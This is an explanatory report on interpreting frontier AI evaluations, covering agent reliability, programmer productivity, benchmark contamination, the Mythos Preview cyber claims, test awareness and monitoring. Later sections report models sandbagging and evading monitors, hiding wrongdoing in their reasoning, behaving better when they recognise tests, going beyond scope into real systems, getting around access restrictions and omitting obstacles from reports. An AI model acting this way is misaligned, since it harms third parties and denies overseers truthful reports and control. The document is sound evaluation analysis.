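| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

The two methods agree exactly at 50% but differ by a factor of four at 99%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

Shorter tasks may not make AI agents' work more reliable. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Both estimates for 99% reliability fall between 2 and 30 minutes. If an agent fails too often on 20-minute tasks, cutting them into 5-minute pieces might therefore help very little.

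Failures also depend on the task more than they would if every attempt had the same, separate chance of success. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now normally runs each task six times. If each attempt had a separate 50% chance of success, an agent would succeed all six times on only about 1 task in 64.

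A company that knows which tasks belong to the reliable third can use the agent for those and get far better than 50% reliability. It has to identify them from its own records, because task length alone doesn't separate them from the tasks where the agent always fails. Retrying the tasks that always fail won't help much either.

### What happens inside the AI companies

Some of the best data on agents at work come from their own developers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly by type of task, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

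Other users can therefore learn little from a single average. At these rates, a team that gave an agent nine monitoring tasks for every coding task would see about 74% succeed, and a team with the opposite mix would see about 30%. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over, and if they choose harder ones as the models improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the models' ability.

The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest spending at $23,000 a day. Few businesses could justify such spending on an agent that fails half of its longer tasks, though prices for a given level of ability may fall.

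OpenAI's agents completed slightly under 50% of tasks that take two to four hours, whereas METR's longest horizon for public models was 27 hours. The models are not all the same, but the gap is large enough to suggest that real requests are much harder to complete than benchmark tasks of equal length.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is even larger at 80% reliability. Naam extrapolated METR's horizons from an index of benchmark scores and got 26.7 hours for the best models in September. This was 133 times the horizon Naam derived from OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one derived from Google's.

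The factor of 133 is probably too high. METR later measured 27 hours at 50% reliability, and an agent's 80% horizon must be shorter than its 50% horizon. Using the 4.9 hours in the table above, the gap would be about 25-fold. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone to complete, which would make the agents look worse. But even a large correction leaves a substantial gap, which is consistent with METR's finding about messy tasks.

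### Do programmers get more done?

Agents score highest in software, where researchers have also measured output most carefully. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomised trials of 4,867 developers at three companies, including Microsoft and Accenture. They found that developers completed 26% more tasks when they had an assistant that suggested code as they typed, though the plausible range is wide, from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more.

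A smaller trial METR published the same year became famous for the opposite result. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they already knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had.

That trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current agents. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) on a newer experiment, METR estimated that programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and that newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both results were consistent with no effect. The new experiment had also become hard to run, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand. AI probably helped most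 on those tasks, so the true benefit was likely larger than these estimates.

METR has since avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each used a randomly assigned model and spent up to eight hours making the same program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that a better model can help people work faster, but the study was a pilot with only one task, and its result could be measured simply by timing the program.

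Studies over longer periods usually measure developers' output by counting changes to code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. By the end, AI was writing about 90% of these changes.

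More code does not necessarily mean more products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who had adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Each generation of tools increased the number of commits, or saved changes.

| Most advanced tool adopted | Increase in commits |
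|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Interactive agent | 140% |
| Autonomous agent | 180% |

Finished work increased much less than commits did. MIT Sloan reports that developers started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, but downloads did not rise to match. Developers chose whether to adopt AI, so those who did may have been planning to write more code anyway. That could exaggerate all of the gains, but it doesn't easily explain why commits rose six times as much as releases.

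### Where the extra output goes

Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. If writing code takes up a share f of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part s times faster, the speed-up for the whole release is:

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

A 180% increase in commits makes s equal to 2.8. If writing code is 36% of the work, the whole process becomes 1.3 times faster, which matches the 30% rise in releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the process would be only about 1.6 times faster. The 36% was chosen to fit the result, and commits may also have become smaller, but the example shows how a large gain on one task can produce a modest gain in products.

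Review is one of the parts that sped up less. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled, and reviewers approved more changes without comment. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study, the company began letting AI approve some changes on its own.

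The fall in the share of pull requests reviewed by humans, from 89% to 68%, understates the growth in unreviewed changes, because the total number of pull requests also rose. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310. The number without human review rose about ninefold, from 11 of the original 100 to about 99 (32%) of the 310.

It is unclear whether this did any damage. The share of changes that were reversed stayed stable, which is reassuring, and some of the changes may have been too trivial to need a person's attention. But a company reverses a change only after someone notices a problem, and security flaws can stay hidden for years.

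Agents may be only part of the reason for lighter review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI use. For changes with such a trace, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests it came partly from who used AI. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use.

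Coordination and demand also limit the gain. Someone has to decide what to build, make sure two teams' changes work together, and explain the result to customers. If ten times as many apps compete for the same users, most of the extra ones will get few downloads, however well the agents wrote them.

### When mistakes are costly

None of these tests measures how much harm a failure does. In the Remote Labor Index, a dull animation and a dangerous engineering drawing would each count as one failed project. Likewise, a program that visibly crashes counts the same toward a time horizon as one that quietly deletes records. Two agents with the same score could therefore do very different amounts of harm in a hospital or a bank.

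The rule for when Watson should buzz also gives a rough idea of which work an agent could do unchecked. With OpenAI's 79% success rate for monitoring training runs, unchecked work is worthwhile only if the loss from a failure is less than about 3.8 times the gain from a success. With the 25% rate for serving code, the loss must be less than a third of the gain. Many decisions in medicine and finance involve far larger losses relative to their gains.

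An agent can be less reliable if its work is checked, but the checks have to be good enough for the stakes. Software companies can run automatic tests, release a change to a few users first and reverse it if something breaks, but a surgeon can't reverse an operation. If a hospital adopted agents as quickly as the company He and colleagues studied, and human review fell as it did there, the hospital would lose its main safeguard while the number of decisions grew.

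Frontier scores are most informative about work that can be checked quickly and objectively, since both training and tests depend on such checks. High-stakes work often can't be checked this way, and METR's results suggest that agents are weaker when such checks are missing. The most promising high-stakes tasks for agents are slow to do but quick to check, such as finding a precedent that a lawyer can read or tracing a payment that an accountant can confirm with the bank.

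## How should a new frontier evaluation be read?

When a developer publishes scores for a new model, other people have to decide whether to buy it, restrict it or prepare for its misuse. The cases so far suggest six questions to answer first:

1. Which decision will the score inform?
2. Which of the five steps from score to benefit did the test cover?
3. Who chose the tasks, and why those?
4. Who ran the test, and on which version of the model?
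5. Could the model have learned the answers in training?
6. What would an error cost, and who would catch it?

A buyer should start with the decision the evaluation will inform, because the same score can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) quotes an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff. A program that identifies irises with 80% accuracy may satisfy a botanist, but someone deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat may want 99% or more. The buyer should therefore write down the lowest acceptable score before looking at the results.

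Averages can also hide errors that matter for the decision. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time for most people but only 60% of the time for a group that makes up 5% of the test. Its overall accuracy is still 96%. A clinic that mainly serves that group needs the 60% figure.

Most benchmarks cover only the first of the five steps, whether the model has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Some also cover the second, whether that ability holds on the users' own cases. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* used complete real-world tasks, and only 31% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. A buyer needs other evidence for the remaining steps, usually from trying the system at work.

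### Who chose the tasks?

Benchmarks with broad names often contain a narrow and somewhat arbitrary set of tasks. Raji and colleagues examined ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tests, both of which researchers treated as measures of general ability. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and cut them to nine or fewer, partly for practical reasons such as licensing. The tests they kept did not adequately cover negation or what speakers imply without stating it. In a 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

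Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark should measure a specific task in a stated setting, because no fixed dataset can represent vision or language in general. Companies have a reason to prefer reading results as evidence of general ability. In 2021, Microsoft called its model's victory over humans on the SuperGLUE language benchmark "an important milestone toward general AI".

*Measuring what Matters* gives some evidence of how common the problem is, which two examples can't show. Its team narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445, and a group of 29 experts answered 21 questions about each. About 78% of the papers defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53% gave evidence that their benchmark was valid. These percentages are rough, because two reviewers who read the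 same papers agreed only moderately. The review also probably missed many benchmarks that companies publish themselves, which now supply many of the headlines.

Readers can find gaps in what a benchmark tests, without using statistics, by asking why its questions were written. *Measuring what Matters* gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's AIME score is a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers.

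A broad claim is more believable if several different tests support it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two criteria from psychology. Tests of the same ability should give similar results, and they should agree less closely with tests of other abilities. If one mathematics benchmark puts a model far ahead and three others don't, the lead probably comes from something peculiar to that benchmark. This partly answers Raji and colleagues, since a varied group of tests can support a broader claim than a single dataset. But the whole group may share a weakness. For example, medical exam questions and simulated patients both gave the model tidier information than real users did.

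### Could the model have seen the answers?

A model may do well on a benchmark because its training data contained the questions. Researchers call this contamination, and *Measuring what Matters* considers it likely even when developers act in good faith, because they train on huge amounts of public text. The paper examines GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, which suggests that they had memorised some of the old ones.

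If a is the model's accuracy on questions it has never seen, and it gets every leaked question right, its measured score is:

score = share leaked + (1 − share leaked) × a

If a model's true accuracy is 60%, but a fifth of the questions have leaked and it answers all of those correctly, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. This eight-point increase is often larger than the gap between two competing models, so contamination can easily reverse their order.

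Contamination can happen even if no model trains on the questions. When hundreds of teams keep whatever methods raise the score on a popular benchmark, the methods gradually come to fit that benchmark. Netflix guarded against this by awarding its prize based on a set of ratings for which it kept the teams' scores secret.

*Measuring what Matters* recommends keeping some questions private and checking regularly for leaks. Benchmark developers can also add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that helps others find the files and exclude them from training. The strongest protection is to ask questions nobody can answer yet, as forecasters do when they test hurricane models on future storms. A hospital or law firm can come close by testing a model on its own recent cases, if those cases are private and newer than the model's training data.

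### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview are a good case for these questions because people used those claims to make several different decisions. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave a limited group of organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to the model to secure important software. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

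Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic called the model's ability to build attacks a "step-change" and a primary reason for the limited release in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. Critics complained that outsiders couldn't check this. Marcus quotes one in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* who wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped it.

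Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence that June and distinguished between finding a software vulnerability and exploiting it, which means turning the weakness into a working attack.

The evidence on exploiting flaws was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because several testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners, and because some of the other tests were so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

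Epoch AI took many of the scores from developers' own publications, but an outside body, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had also tested the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that in the institute's later tests, the newer version completed one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

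Contamination may have raised some scores, since several benchmarks use old flaws. One contains 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025, and Mythos Preview exploited all of them. But Anthropic's researchers also tested the model on flaws that nobody knew about, and contamination can't explain the discovery of those.

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret because every benchmark of this ability had become too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI instead counted serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

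May's count was about 3.6 times the baseline, but Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If the organisations spent 2.5 times as much on searching, and the number of flaws they found grew in proportion, the new model had to be only about 1.4 times as productive as the old methods to reach that count. Nobody has published the spending figures that would show how much of the increase came from the model itself.

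The maintainers of curl, a widely audited code library, could make a more direct comparison because they had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. A less carefully checked program might have benefited more. Mozilla, for example, judged the model to be as capable as elite security researchers.

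Epoch AI concluded that the practical advantage in finding flaws probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. At curl, four out of five reports were false alarms, which doesn't fit this especially well, although five reports are too few to tell. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from another think tank, gives a more positive assessment and describes significant advances in both abilities. The disagreement partly depends on what Mythos Preview is compared with. It clearly found many flaws that people had missed for years, but we don't know how many an older model would have found with the same budget.

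For a company deciding how quickly to install security updates, the result on exploiting flaws matters most. Epoch AI thought that companies would have to fix flaws much faster if such models became widely available. That result is little help to a programmer deciding whether to pay for Mythos Preview instead of a cheaper model. The programmer needs to run both models on the same code with the same budget.

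The comparison also went out of date quickly. In June, Epoch AI named ExploitBench one of the new tests hard enough to separate the leading models. By September, OpenAI's next flagship had scored 100% on it, according to *GPT-6 Astra*.

### Benefits and dangers

If a model promises a benefit, its score tends to overstate what users will get, because each of the later steps can fail. If a model has a dangerous ability, its score may understate what a determined person could do with it. An attacker can try many times, give the model better tools and choose the weakest target, and needs to succeed only once. If p is the chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is:

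1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 30% | More than 99% |

Epoch AI's notes show that most hacking tests count the average success of a single attempt, but OpenAI counts some simulated network attacks as solved if any of 16 attempts works. The single-attempt figure is more useful to a customer who needs the job done properly the first time, while a government worried about attacks learns more from the figure for many attempts.

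Danger scores can also be too high. A real defender may notice the first failed attack and block the next fifteen. ExploitGym, one of the tests in Epoch AI's index, gives the model a description of each flaw and switches off standard protections. Quinn, a journalist who covered the British institute's first evaluation, reports that the institute could not determine from it whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

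A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. A low score from it on a dangerous ability is therefore less reassuring than one from a model that couldn't hide what it can do, though the finding isn't evidence that GPT-6 Astra has sandbagged on its own initiative.

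### When the model recognises the test

Good behaviour is even harder to measure because a frontier model, unlike an AI system that reads X-rays, may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 2% of real tasks, never does so when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of tests. The measured rate will be 0.2%, a tenth of the real one. Running more tests of the same kind will only make the 0.2% estimate more precise, not bring it closer to 2%.

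Anthropic faced this problem in 2025 with a much smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic did not publish full results for one set of extreme scenarios because the model's output often included remarks that it was in a test, and the company did not trust the results to represent real situations. This account comes from the model's system card, the developer's published document about its tests, as quoted by the programmer Willison.

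The problem has persisted as models improved. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found little misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra but said this was not substantial evidence of how well the model was aligned, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Apollo's reason, quoted in the newsletter Transformer, was that the model showed higher rates of test awareness. The next version showed even more signs of recognising tests, according to the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) listed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

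Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as part of a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. A model that would never attack a system it knew to be real could still do harm if it believed the system was simulated.

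In another case, the British institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate for this test could be from about 11% to 35%. The result is also weak evidence about ordinary use, because the testers had turned off the safeguards that come with Anthropic's generally available models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet, and that researchers weren't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

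Problems have also appeared outside hacking tests. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and getting around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal, but it withheld the organisations' names and many details, so outsiders can't easily check that judgement.

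Tests built from real work may be harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks based on its staff's use of its coding agent, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This seems more informative than a few invented scenarios, but the new rate could still be high if the predecessor's was, and an automated check may miss some misbehaviour.

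### Who gains from the headline?

A headline about a new model helps its developer attract customers, staff and investors. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". One piece of evidence was a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. The previous model did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

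Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limitations, noting that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Even if the model did not know it was being tested, zero failures in 300 independent trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, an agent that handles a million similar tasks could fail about 10,000 times. OpenAI deserves credit for the caveat, but far more people will have seen the launch announcement.

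A frightening result can be good publicity too, because it implies that the model is powerful. The critic Marcus quotes accused Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden". But Anthropic also gave up general sales of the model for a time and offered its partners up to $100 million in credits. Those credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, but few companies would give up that much for a claim they did not believe. By contrast, IBM started selling its cancer adviser before anyone had tested it properly.

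Developers do publish some bad news about their own models. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, partly because it was less likely to reveal wrongdoing in its written reasoning. Mowshowitz lists, among the highlights for GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model, Sol, that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

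These findings are fairly credible, because OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from exaggerating the faults. But the company released all three models anyway, so its openness doesn't show that a bad result would stop a launch.

If a developer holds back a model and keeps changing it until it passes the same alignment tests, the final pass is weaker evidence than a pass on the first try, for the same reason that a popular benchmark loses value as teams adapt to it. Outsiders can't tell from the published score whether this has happened. The best safeguard would be a final test that the developer has not used while revising the model.

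### Are field trials too slow?

Developers can reasonably object that trials with real users always test an old model. Bean and colleagues collected the data for their trial of medical chatbots between August and October 2024 and published the results 16 months later, in February 2026. At the doubling time METR reported in November 2026, the length of task an agent can complete would grow about 20-fold over a gap that long.

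Most of that delay came after the researchers had spent about three months collecting their data. They can shorten this later stage by sharing drafts and by preparing their analysis in advance. Repeating the trial with a new model would also be much quicker than designing the first one, since the scenarios and scoring rules already exist.

Developers can also use an old trial to decide what to fix and test next. People left out important symptoms when they described their problem. A more knowledgeable model won't necessarily fix this, but one that asks better questions might. And if a trial shows that an older version helps patients, a hospital can keep using it until there is good evidence for a replacement, provided the developer still supplies it.

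Some decisions can't wait even three months, and developers already use faster methods. Each has a weakness that a trial with a comparison group would not have.

**Staged release** gives a model to a small group first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a limited preview for trusted partners, held at the US government's request. If a model seriously harms one user in 1,000, a preview with 1,000 users has a 63% chance of including at least one such case, and a preview with 5,000 users has a more than 99% chance. Someone still has to notice the harm and connect it with the model, which is easy when an agent deletes a database but hard when a patient gets worse, because patients also get worse without AI. Early partners are also usually experts, so they may avoid mistakes that ordinary users would make.

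Anthropic could have learned more from Project Glasswing with little extra effort. It was already limiting access, so it could have picked some of the participating teams at random to start with Mythos Preview and given the others an older model and the same budget. After a few weeks, everyone would have switched to the new model. The difference between the groups would have shown how much the model itself improved the search for flaws. Some important software would have had to wait, which is hard to defend if attackers might get a similar model soon, but limiting the lottery to less urgent projects would have avoided most of this problem.

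**Continuous monitoring** covers far more use than any trial. When outside customers use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it checks all of the model's tool use for signs of misaligned behaviour. But monitoring can miss incidents for months. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three of its four break-ins. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, because the first search had missed a set of records. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

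Even a perfect record of what a model did would not show what would have happened without it. A hospital's monitoring system can detect that a chatbot recommended the wrong dose, but not whether patients recover more often than they would have with their doctor alone. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers asked it to, so monitoring may become less dependable just as people rely on it more.

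**A trial that can swap models** is a randomised trial in which researchers replace the model whenever a better one has passed basic safety checks. They compare each version only with the control group from the same period, so that a change in the season or the mix of patients doesn't look like an effect of the upgrade.

A trial that changes models partway through gives a less certain estimate of each version's effect. If 12,000 patients take part over a year and the trial uses three models for equal periods, each model has only 4,000 patients, and the margin of error for its effect is about 1.7 times as wide as for the whole trial. The combined result is still useful because a hospital that buys an AI service usually gets a series of models, not one fixed version.

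But a good average could hide a harmful upgrade. Suppose two of the versions each prevent 10 treatment failures per 1,000 patients and the third causes 5. The average benefit would be 5 failures prevented per 1,000, even though the hospital might now be using the harmful version. The researchers should therefore decide before the trial starts what result would make them return to the previous model, and monitor each upgrade closely in its first weeks.
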